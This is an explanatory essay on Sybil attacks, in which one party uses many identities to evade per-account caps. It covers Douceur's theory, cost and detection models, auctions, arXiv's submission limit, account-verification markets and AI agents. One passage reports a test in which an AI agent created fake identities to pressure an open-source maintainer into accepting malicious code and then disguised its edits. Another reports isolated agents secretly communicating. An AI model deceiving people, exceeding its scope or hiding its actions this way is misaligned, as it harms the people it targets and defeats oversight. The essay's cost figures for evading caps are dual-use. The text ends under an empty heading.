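# Sybil Evasion of Per-Agent Caps

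## Caps, identities and the Sybil attack

Many systems limit what one participant may do. A web service may accept 100 requests a minute from one API key, the credential a program uses to access the service (a rate limit). A forum may allow each account 100 comments a day (a usage quota), and a ticket shop may sell four seats to each customer (a purchase limit). A futures exchange may set the largest number of contracts that one trader can hold (a position limit). A poll may count one vote per account. Each of these is a cap, a limit on how much one identity may do, buy, hold or vote in a given period. An identity is whatever the system counts as one participant, such as an account, an API key, a cryptocurrency wallet or the registration of an AI agent. When the identity is an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions in a loop, the limit is a per-agent cap.

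A cap applies to each identity, but the people who set it usually want to limit the party behind the identities. Someone who runs fifty accounts can keep each one within its limit and still take fifty times the intended share. Computer scientists call posing as many participants a Sybil attack, after *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The technique is much older than AI agents, but agents make it easier. They also complicate caps, because it is often unclear what should count as one agent.

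### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and within days advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz then found a key to the site's whole production database in code sent to every visitor's browser. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the table of owners listed about 17,000 people, one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register or check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person using a script.

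Most of the 1.5 million registered agents did nothing visible. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 that posted or commented in the first 61 days. A few owners with enormous batches could also produce the average of 88 agents per owner, even if most owners had only one. The true number of people may be lower than 17,000, because owners confirmed an agent by email and a post on X, as Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Form Without Function*, and anyone with several X accounts could appear as several owners. The 1.5 million figure was therefore nearly useless as a count of independent participants. Tran (2026) concluded in *Lessons from Moltbook* that a handful of operators could inflate a population that seemed independent.

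Meta agreed to buy the site in March 2026. A Meta executive quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* described the attraction as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

### Why designers cap each agent

The familiar reason for a cap is to share out something scarce. Caps on AI agents can also damp automated activity, slowing it so that it does not build into a cascade. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives the example of a market in which agents shop for consumers. One seller cuts its price a little, and a great many agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, and the cycle starts again. The report's controls include compulsory delays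 before a transaction takes effect, market-wide pauses, and hard limits on how often each agent may act or call a tool.

A per-agent cap damps a cascade by limiting how much each agent can add to it. If N agents may each act c times a day, the total cannot exceed N × c actions a day, but the cap does not limit N.

Moltbook offers a rough test of how much that matters. On 8 February 2026 the site restricted new agents to three posts, twenty comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the week before with the week after and found that first-day actions per new agent fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96. Over the same two weeks the number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629. Multiplying these figures shows that total first-day actions fell by 66%, from about 806,000 to 272,000. But total first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000, because there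 were nearly three times as many new agents and their average only fell from 3.78 posts to 3.57 (more than the permitted three, so the cap cannot have held for everyone). There is no sign in these figures that anyone registered extra agents to get round the rule. The site's growth alone was enough to increase total posts despite the cap. An earlier limit of 100 comments a day, with a 20-second pause between comments, had no visible effect on the population-wide data for much the same reason.

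### Douceur's argument

N stays under control only if the system can tell when two identities belong to different parties. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that this is practically impossible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which machines store data or run tasks for one another. These systems give copies of the same file or task to several remote machines so that no single hostile machine can ruin it, but this protection fails if one party controls all the copies.

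In this argument, an entity is the actual machine or party, and an identity is the lasting name it presents to others, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a cryptographic key. The setting favors the defender because every message arrives within a bounded time and the cryptography works. With no authority to consult, a participant can only test a newcomer directly or rely on other participants who vouch for it.

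A direct test has to demand something that one entity could not do under two names at once. The tester can require newcomers to reply very quickly, store large blocks of random data, or solve a puzzle. In Douceur's example of a puzzle, the tester sends a random number, and the newcomer must find text to put before and after it so that the hash of the whole ends in a given number of zero bits. The newcomer has to search by trial and error, with effort that doubles for each extra zero, but the tester can check the answer with a single calculation. But the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times at once and hold ρ identities.

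That bound holds only if the tester checks all identities simultaneously. If it checks newcomers one after another, an attacker can pass, free its computer, and pass again under a new name any number of times. Storage tests are a partial exception because the tester can keep requesting new excerpts of the stored data, but this occupies most of every participant's disk indefinitely.

Vouching does not solve this problem. Suppose a participant accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch. Attackers who number at least q, or who have the resources to pass q tests between them, can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can divide the participants into groups of q and show each group a different identity, reusing the same computer. Each identity then has q honest participants to vouch for it. With 1,000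 honest participants and ten required vouchers, the attacker gets 100 identities. A system that could survive a third of its identities being hostile would then survive only one hostile entity in 300.

So a system with no authority would need participants to have nearly equal resources and everyone to test every identity at the same time. If it accepts identities that others vouch for, it would also need to require more vouchers than there are faulty participants. Douceur thought these conditions could not be justified as assumptions or met in a large system.

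The proofs are short and hard to dispute on their own terms, but they rule out only a guaranteed defence, and many applications can work with less. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that researchers kept proposing resource tests as a minimal defence, to discourage attackers and limit how many identities each could hold. This may be enough for a cap, provided an extra identity costs more than it brings in.

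The result also covers only systems without a central authority, and most caps are run by an organization that can act as one. An exchange, a ticket seller or an AI company can demand a passport or a payment card, and its cap is then about as reliable as the issuer's checks. Douceur warned that designers overlook this kind of dependence. The storage system CFS identified each machine partly by its internet address, so it relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates the allocation of addresses. A proposed privacy feature for IPv6, the newer address system, would have weakened CFS even if CFS's own code stayed the same. Moltbook relied on X in a similar way.

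### Four situations with the same record

For AI agents, Reid and colleagues define a Sybil attack as a single party posing as many "ostensibly independent counterparties". Most of their examples concern influence, such as fake identities that praise one another in a reputation system or voice a false consensus. They also count attacks in which a party takes over other agents instead of registering its own, which stretches the term beyond its 2002 meaning. Evading a cap is less demanding than faking influence, because an identity only has to be a separate entry in somebody's records to collect another allowance, whereas a fake reviewer has to convince readers that it is independent.

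Suppose a shop limits each account to four units, and 100 accounts buy four each. The shop's records show 400 units sold and no breach of the limit. One party may have secretly controlled all 100 accounts, a company may have openly run 100 purchasing agents, 100 separate buyers may have agreed to buy up the stock, or one buyer may have rented the accounts of 100 real people.

Hidden control of several accounts leaves traces, though they are not always conclusive. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those in the sample that Li (2026) examined in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Li attributes all four to one controller, mainly because of their timing. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap was 12 seconds. But the comments were more varied than the site's average, and about as similar across the four accounts as within each one, which Li concedes could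 mean several operators or deliberately varied text. Whoever ran the accounts had little need to spread the comments over more of them, because evidently nobody was enforcing Moltbook's cap. The four accounts posted 118,199 comments on 5 February, when Moltbook's instructions to agents already allowed only 100 per account per day. Staying within that limit would have taken nearly 1,200 accounts.

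A company that runs its agents openly has no deception to detect. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a firm with fifty agents, each managing one product line and allowed to place supplier orders of up to $50,000. The firm can tolerate $250,000 of unhedged exposure in a trading day, which five full-sized orders would use up. A single price alert can trigger many of the agents at once. In the paper's example, checking each order separately lets the fleet exceed the daily limit by a factor of 2.4. Because the firm knows it owns all fifty agents, it can add up their orders.

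Adding up agents' activity by owner doesn't prevent collusion, because the colluding agents have different owners. The pricing agents of rival sellers may each learn that undercutting provokes a matching cut, and settle on high prices without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after algorithmic pricing arrived. They also describe a hybrid of collusion and the Sybil attack, in which one party fakes a crowd of independent traders to escape competition enforcement. Outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish this crowd from a real one.

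Rented accounts pose a different problem because their identity documents are all genuine. The same report recommends giving each human at most one root credential and binding every agent to a human. An account rented from a real person can satisfy both requirements while someone else gives the orders. An identity check at sign-up does not record this change of control.

### Why agents are harder to count than people

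Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, a researcher of online communities, that some people claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy limit how many accounts people can run by hand, because somebody has to write the posts. Agents remove most of that limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts the marginal cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities near zero. It adds that proofs of personhood, which rest on a body or on social ties, do not transfer to software, and that no current standard guarantees that a system can count AI voters as distinct entities.

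Agents also multiply in ordinary use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the defaults as twenty running at once, nested up to three layers deep. However, a resumed sub-agent takes a slot without being blocked by the concurrency limit, and one mode does not enforce that limit at all.

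Suppose such a user sends the agents to a website for a single task, and the site allows 100 requests a minute per agent. In their glossary, Reid and colleagues count every running instance with its own context as a distinct entity. By that definition, the user has 21 agents and may make 2,100 requests a minute. If the site counts the main agent and its helpers as one, the limit is 100. The user's limit therefore depends on how the site counts agents, even when nobody is trying to evade the cap.

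Counting usage by user rather than by agent keeps a person from gaining a larger allowance by running more agents. However, a single request can fan out into hundreds of tool calls within seconds, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that ordinary per-user limiters cannot slow this down without blocking legitimate work. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) nevertheless proposes a similar scheme, in which authenticated agents would inherit the subscription of the person they represent and anonymous agents would get the rate-limited access of an anonymous human visitor. The inherited subscription limits a person's total usage only if all their agents share one allowance. If each agent receives its own copy, a subscriber with twenty agents has in effect twenty subscriptions. The anonymous tier remains open to Sybil attacks because nothing connects ten anonymous agents to the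 one person who may be running them.

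## When splitting a task across identities pays

Whether anyone bothers to run ten anonymous agents instead of one depends on what each extra identity costs and what it brings in. Suppose a buyer wants Q units of something and the cap allows q units per identity. The buyer needs Q/q identities, rounded up. If each identity costs c to obtain and run, evading the cap adds about c/q to the cost of each unit. Let v be the gain on a unit, meaning what it is worth to the buyer minus its ordinary price. Splitting pays when v is greater than c/q, so the cap deters it only if

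c > v × q

Suppose a shop limits each customer to four of a new toy, which resellers can sell for $100 more than they paid. Each extra account earns a reseller $400, so the cap stops resellers only if an account costs more than $400. If accounts cost $10, a reseller who wants 100 toys needs 25 accounts, which cost $250, and makes $9,750 after paying for them.

The cost c may be the market price of a ready-made account, or the price of a phone number plus the time it takes to register. If the identity lasts, its owner can spread this cost over many allowances. Under a daily quota, for example, a $5 registration fee on an account that lasts 100 days adds five cents to the cost of each day's allowance.

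Honest customers also pay c, so a shop that charged everyone $401 to register would deter nearly all the people it set the cap to help, as well as resellers. The shop needs to make a second identity far harder to get than the first. A passport check comes close, since many people already have one passport and few can get another. However, a reseller can still rent other people's accounts.

### Adding the risk of detection

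If the shop catches each false account with probability p, and getting caught costs the reseller L, the condition becomes

c + pL > v × q

Suppose the shop catches one account in five and cancels its order with a refund. The reseller loses the $400 gain on each caught account, so the expected loss pL is $80 per account, and an account still has to cost more than $320 to deter splitting. If accounts cost $10 and cancellation is the only penalty, the shop would have to catch more than 97.5% of them. At a detection rate of one in five, the loss would have to exceed $1,950 per caught account.

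The shop can't easily impose a loss of that size on a throwaway account, which has nothing to forfeit except its current order and any deposit. The shop does better if catching one account leads it to the rest of the batch. If a reseller runs 50 accounts and the shop has an independent 2% chance of catching each, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one. If the accounts share a payment card or a delivery address, the shop may be able to cancel all 50 orders once it catches one.

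An account cost below the threshold can still limit how many accounts one party opens, because the gain from each additional one usually shrinks. Suppose the first toy brings the reseller $100 and each further toy brings 25 cents less than the one before. If accounts cost $200 each, the reseller stops at 50 accounts and 200 toys, because the fiftieth account brings in $202.50 and the fifty-first would bring in only $198.50. If accounts cost $10 each, the reseller would buy nearly twice as many toys.

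### What splitting does to damping

The toy shop has a fixed stock, so splitting changes who gets the toys but not how many the shop sells. With damping there is no fixed stock, and every extra identity raises the total load the cap allows.

Suppose 1,000 principals use a system that can safely absorb 100,000 actions a day. The designer allows each agent 100 actions a day, expecting one agent per principal. If 50 of the principals run 100 agents each and the rest run one, the resulting 5,950 agents can take 595,000 actions a day, almost six times the safe load, without any agent exceeding its limit.

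Lowering the cap from 100 actions per agent to 16 limits the existing agents to 95,200 actions in total. The 950 principals with one agent lose 84% of their allowance, but each of the other 50 can return to its old volume of 10,000 actions by running 625 agents instead of 100. Each of those 50 then needs about six times as many identities per action, which will restrain it if an identity costs a few dollars, but hardly at all if an identity costs a fraction of a cent.

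Cascades also make splitting harder to deter, because v changes over time. In Reid and colleagues' shopping market, the first agents to reach a seller that has cut its price get the bargain, so an extra identity is worth most during the rush that the cap is supposed to slow. A cost that deters splitting on a quiet day may be too low during a rush. A waiting period for new identities would stop people from registering more mid-rush, but not from stocking up beforehand. The splitter also bears only a small share of the damage from overload, unless the price of each action rises with the total load.

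### Auctions and false names

The $100 gain on each toy exists because the shop charges less than some people would pay. An auction would remove much of that gain, but it may not make extra names useless. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if a bidder can never do better than by bidding honestly under one name, whatever the other bidders do.

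In a combinatorial auction, people bid on several goods at once and may value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its parts. The standard design is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which bidders state what each bundle is worth to them and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. If each bidder can use only one identity, bidding honestly is always the best strategy.

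Suppose two goods, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 values them at 6 each, or 12 together. Bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at 8. If bidder 1 bids under one name, it wins both goods and pays 8, because bidder 2 would otherwise have won the pair, which it values at 8.

Now bidder 1 enters under two names, one bidding 6 for A and the other 6 for B. Both win, since their combined bid of 12 is still more than 8. Without the first name, the highest total value for the others would be 8, with the pair going to bidder 2. With it, their total is 6, the value that the second name puts on B. The first name therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2. The second name pays 2 by the same calculation, so bidder 1 gets both goods for 4 instead of 8. Each name's payment is reduced by the value that the other receives, as though they were different people.

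Bidding above true value makes this worse. If each name bids 8, the other bidders receive 8 in reported value whether or not that name takes part, so both names pay nothing. Someone who values the goods at only 1 each could do the same to take the pair from a bidder who values it at 8.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no redesign can fully solve the problem. No combinatorial auction can be false-name-proof and also Pareto efficient, which here means that the goods always go where their total value is highest. The proof works with the same numbers:

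1. Let one person want only A, at 6, and another want only B, at 6, against a rival who values the pair at 8. Efficiency gives the goods to the first two. Either of them would still have won with a bid just over 2, and the auction cannot charge an honest bidder more than the bid. So it cannot charge much more than 2 for a bid of 6 either, or the bidder would gain by understating.
2. Let one person hold both values, 6 for A and 6 for B. This person could pay about 4 by posing as two. A false-name-proof auction therefore cannot charge much more than 4 under one name.
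3. Let a different person value the goods at 3 each, or 6 together, against the same rival. Efficiency gives the pair to the rival. But this person can claim to value the goods at 6 each, win both for about 4, and come out about 2 ahead. Honesty is no longer the best strategy, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem allows bidders to value bundles in any way, including all-or-nothing. It assumes that they know their own values privately, care only about what they win and pay, and owe nothing if they stay out. They can invent names but cannot impersonate a real rival, and the auctioneer does not know which names belong together. Extra names are free in this model. In the example, a second name saves bidder 1 at most 8, so splitting would not pay if a name cost more than that.

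Under VCG, splitting brings no gain if a new bidder never adds more to the total value when more rivals are already present. The example violates this condition because a bid of 6 for A adds nothing to the total of 8 when only bidder 2 is present, but raises it from 8 to 12 once somebody has bid 6 for B. The condition holds when the goods are identical units and each bidder values an additional unit no more than the one before. Requests to a web service often meet this condition, but a job that is useless until it finishes does not.

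A false-name-proof auction can still be vulnerable to collusion between real people. In another of the paper's examples, two bidders who prefer different goods each pay 8 if they bid honestly, but nothing if both pretend to want only the good they prefer.

Sellers who set purchase limits often don't want an auction at all, because they don't want everything to go to the highest bidders. One alternative is to fix a price and draw a winner at random from those willing to pay it. Yokoo and colleagues point out that extra names defeat this too. Against 99 rivals, one entry has a 1% chance of winning and 100 entries have about 50%. (Quadratic voting, in which each additional vote costs a voter more than the last, also rewards people who spread their votes over several names.)

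But a lottery does lower the identity cost needed for deterrence. Suppose the toy shop draws one winner from those 100 entrants, and the prize is the right to buy four toys with a total resale gain of $400. A second entry raises the chance of winning by a little under one percentage point, which is worth about $3.92. A cost of $5 per identity would therefore deter a second entry, whereas without the lottery the cost had to exceed $400.

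### Reputation that Sybils cannot inflate

A system can also make new identities less valuable by giving them small allowances until they earn a reputation, but this only works if Sybils cannot supply the reputation themselves. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, modeled a reputation system as a fixed network of participants and a function that turns the links between them into scores. They proved that no symmetric function, such as a count of good reviews, is Sybil-proof. Traupman later explained that a function is symmetric if relabeling the participants leaves the reputations unchanged.

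Symmetric scoring fails because a participant with a poor score can create enough Sybils to copy the whole network, link for link. The attacker then controls a copy of the most trusted member, which must receive the same score as the original because it has the same pattern of links. Giving everybody an equal score would avoid the problem but make the scores useless.

Asymmetric functions measure trust from a particular starting point. For these functions, Cheng and Friedman found conditions, based on paths and flows through the network, under which Sybils do not help. Suppose Ann trusts Ben up to 5, Ben trusts Carl up to 3, and trust flows along these links like water through pipes. However many Sybils Carl creates behind him, no more than 3 units of trust can reach them from Ann, and he cannot use them to raise his own score above 3.

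This protection is too weak to enforce a cap. If the system measures Carl's Sybils one at a time, each of them can also have a score of 3. A service that allowed 100 requests to every identity with a score of 3 would give Carl 100 requests for each Sybil. To limit him to one allowance, the service would have to divide the flow that reaches him among all the identities behind him.

A similar problem arises in file-sharing networks, where members earn standing by doing work for one another. A trusted member can vouch for its own Sybils and let them consume other people's work without doing any themselves. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) therefore propose stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the most profitable of these attacks.

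### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), has allowed each submitter two new papers per calendar month. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a practical limit used to restrict how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv introduced the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

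Submissions then rose again, by 4.4% to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. Much of this increase would be expected even if no authors had got round the cap. Submissions have grown by an average of about 2.8% a month since September 2024, and that growth alone would have brought October to roughly 41,500. October is also a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, though this may understate the change because both months had 22 weekdays.

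The cap affects only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers in a month. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who attributes the strain on moderators to "a relatively small proportion of authors" with many low-quality papers. If 1,000 people had each planned four papers and sent two, the cap would have removed 2,000 papers, and a modest number of new submitters could have replaced them, since the cap doesn't limit how many people submit. If the cap held without exception, at least 21,076 different accounts submitted papers in October, which is plausible for a server of arXiv's size.

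Still, collaborators can easily split their submissions, because the rule counts a paper only against the person who submits it, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. Five regular collaborators can post ten papers a month between them. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would have different co-authors submit, and Avasthi (2026) observed that arXiv tells co-authors in its FAQ to coordinate who submits. She argued that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, could rotate submitters in the same way. Both wrote in the first two days of the policy, and neither had evidence that anyone was doing this.

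In the cost condition, c is close to zero for a group that already has several registered co-authors. An outsider who wants to invent a submitter faces more obstacles. Under arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, submitters must register and authors are expected to submit their own work. Since January, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author; previously, an academic email address was enough. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so an extra submitter is worth less to anyone whose papers are often rejected. If moderators reject half of them, two more submissions yield one more posted paper on average.

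The loss L depends on the paper's content. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, but CERN Courier (2026) reports that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that do not exist. The penalty gives a co-author a reason not to lend an unused slot to a careless colleague, but it does not discourage a group from taking turns submitting competent papers, which the rules allow.

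There appear to be no published figures on how often co-authors took turns submitting in October. arXiv could check this in its own records by tracking the people who submitted more than two papers in September. If their names appeared on as many papers in October but more of their co-authors submitted them, the cap mainly changed who the submitter was.

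## How many identities are obtained and what they cost

Co-authors who take turns submitting to arXiv already have their own accounts. Anyone else who wants many identities has to register, buy, rent or steal them, or find a service that gives each customer several. These sources differ in price and in how long the identities last.

### Free registration

When registration is free, the main obstacle to opening an extra account is the sign-up form. Many sites add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Businesses in low-wage regions pay workers to solve these puzzles for customers. *ProCAPTCHA*, a 2024 proposal for a new type of CAPTCHA, puts their prices as low as $1 to $3 per 1,000 puzzles, a fraction of a cent per account.

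*Recruitment and Retention of Rural-Dwelling Young Adults* describes a digital healthy-eating trial whose free sign-up form drew 536 responses, 279 of which the researchers judged fraudulent. In the first of several bot attacks, which began in September 2023, 82% of responses were fraudulent. The researchers added a password, the answer to "What color is a carrot?", but the bots returned the next day and submitted all 46 responses in that attack. The researchers then required people to email them for a password, and later added two-factor authentication. Each step also made signing up more work for honest volunteers.

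### The price of a phone check

Many sites ask for a phone number and text a code to it, to confirm that a person is registering. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers sell these verifications one at a time. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge track the prices across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which they presented in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025).

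According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors and kept the ten with the most web traffic. From these they chose vendors that published both prices and stock and sold verifications of comparable quality. A script collects the prices and stock for each country and platform every day, and the index averages the prices, weighted by the number of verifications on offer. A large supply of cheap verifications would therefore pull the average down even if nobody bought them.

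The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The last column applies the cost condition to a shop that allows four units per account. It shows the gain per unit above which splitting is profitable, if verification is the only cost and the shop never catches anyone.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Splitting pays above a gain per unit of |
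|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1.23 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $0.81 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.065 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.025 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.02 |

An American verification costs 26 cents, less than a thousandth of the $400 needed to deter splitting in the toy shop. That cost does little for damping either. In the earlier example, each heavy user needed 525 more agents to make up for the lower cap, and American verifications for those agents would cost the user $136.50, paid once.

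The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. These high prices protect only services that require a local number. Roozenbeek points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing, so the price that matters for Facebook is the lowest among the countries whose numbers it accepts. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, but those operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

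Prices also vary by platform. The global average was 8 cents for Shopify, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Demand affects these prices too, so they are not a reliable ranking of the platforms' defences. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so the researchers think influence campaigns have to buy local ones. At the global average prices, these increases come to 11 and 15 cents, which would be unlikely to deter a political campaign.

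A phone check gives small sites especially little protection. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and Dek says vendors recoup its cost from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. A ticket shop that introduces a phone check may therefore face vendors who already own the cards they need.

A working account can also cost more than the listed price. The researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. At 26 cents per attempt with no refund for failures, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of phone number. Many platforms recognize and block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks much like any other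 customer's.

The price may therefore help test a defence. Suppose a platform starts rejecting virtual numbers, and its verifications then become more expensive while those for other platforms in the same country do not. If demand has not changed, the new rule is probably costing attackers money.

### Accounts made in bulk, bought, rented or stolen

Some operators create accounts long before anyone uses them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan. A script had registered them in bursts and apparently generated their names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of Hindi letters. Most of the accounts were dormant, and Meta believes the operator was probably storing them until they looked old enough to pass as genuine, perhaps to sell to other scammers.

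Dormant accounts are hard to detect from their behavior because they do almost nothing. But storing them is risky, as the Pakistani operator discovered, because a platform may remove them before they are used. If it removes half of a stockpile, the cost per surviving account doubles.

Accounts that already have a history are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that sells several grades of TikTok account, including new accounts, accounts with 1,000 followers, and accounts labeled as having passed China's real-name check. Another seller offers Google advertising accounts with an established reputation for between £5 and €300. The top of that range is the only price here close to the toy shop's $400 threshold, and the buyers run large scam advertising campaigns.

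Renting from real people works differently because the owner can bargain. An owner who knows that four toys will bring $400 may ask for a good part of it, so the rent can rise with the value of the allowance. If many people have unused accounts, competition would keep the rent low, as it would for rented credentials that certify a unique person. The owner can also take the account back or keep the toys, so renting is better suited to short jobs. For some jobs, buyers can pay for the activity instead of an account. A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or €0.05 each.

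A stolen account comes with its owner's history and any identity checks the owner has passed, but it may stop working as soon as the owner or the platform notices the theft. Meta found a Russian influence network that ran its Facebook pages with both stolen and fake accounts. Meta also caught people trying to get its AI models to produce phishing pages to collect Facebook and Instagram passwords.

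### Extra keys and sub-agents

Some services give each customer several identities. If an AI company caps usage per API key and lets each account create ten keys, a customer or reseller gets ten allowances without paying extra for the keys. The keys last as long as the account. However, the company knows which account owns each key, so it can prevent this by applying the cap to the combined usage of an account's keys.

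The only expense of running a sub-agent is the computation it uses, and it may exist for just a few minutes. The company running the main agent can see which sub-agents it starts, but the operator of a website they visit may be unable to tell that they belong together. Agents that are run separately may also end up working together. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and pooled their work.

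### Agents that create identities unasked

In the cases so far, a person or company decided to acquire the extra identities. In July 2026, an AI agent did so without anyone asking it to, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tests placed seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

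In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

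The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed, so the error doesn't explain all of the misbehavior. AISI says it saw only a few such events and cannot yet say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm outside the tests.

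The agent obtained its identities to gain influence, not a larger allowance, but an agent could use the same ability to get around a cap. An operator may honestly declare every agent it runs and still leave out accounts that one of them has created. The accounts can also outlast the agent. One agent in the tests left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

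### Influence campaigns run by agents

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake social media accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), investigators linked the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private firms. The agents, which ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted from them.

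A campaign can reach a sizable audience with a few dozen accounts. The Iran-linked network described in Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, few enough for one person to run by hand. Its Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) probably describes the same network when it reports that Iranian accounts posing as ordinary Americans had nearly 80,000 followers.

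IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, worked with far more accounts. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that it had bought 10,000 and given them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 worked. Each working account therefore cost about ten times the average purchase price. IntelEye still had to buy accounts even though agents wrote the comments. Sellek called the project defensive research and said the comments were not very successful at increasing engagement.

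It is less clear whether agents have increased the number of fake accounts overall. In August 2026 Meta wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use agents at scale. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese influence accounts on X now behave more like people, instead of flooding the site with easily generated posts. According to Cyber Security News, Two Six found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country in 2024, 2025 and 2026, while both countries' operators halved the number of posts. The operators reused older accounts for new campaigns instead of having agents create more. These counts come from software trained to recognize inauthentic accounts, so they may miss the ones that agents disguise best.

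## Purchase limits on tickets and sneakers

Ticket brokers, who buy tickets to resell, also use accounts in bulk, but they can earn back the cost of an account with a single sale. Artists often charge less for a ticket than some fans would pay, and sneaker companies do the same with limited editions, so each extra account lets a reseller buy another allowance of underpriced goods.

For Taylor Swift's Eras Tour in 2023, the Maryland broker Key Investment Group (KIG) bought 2,280 tickets at an average of $327 each and resold them at an average of $861. These averages are calculated from totals in the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which began a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The figures for brokers in this section are the government's allegations, not findings by a court.

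### What each account earned

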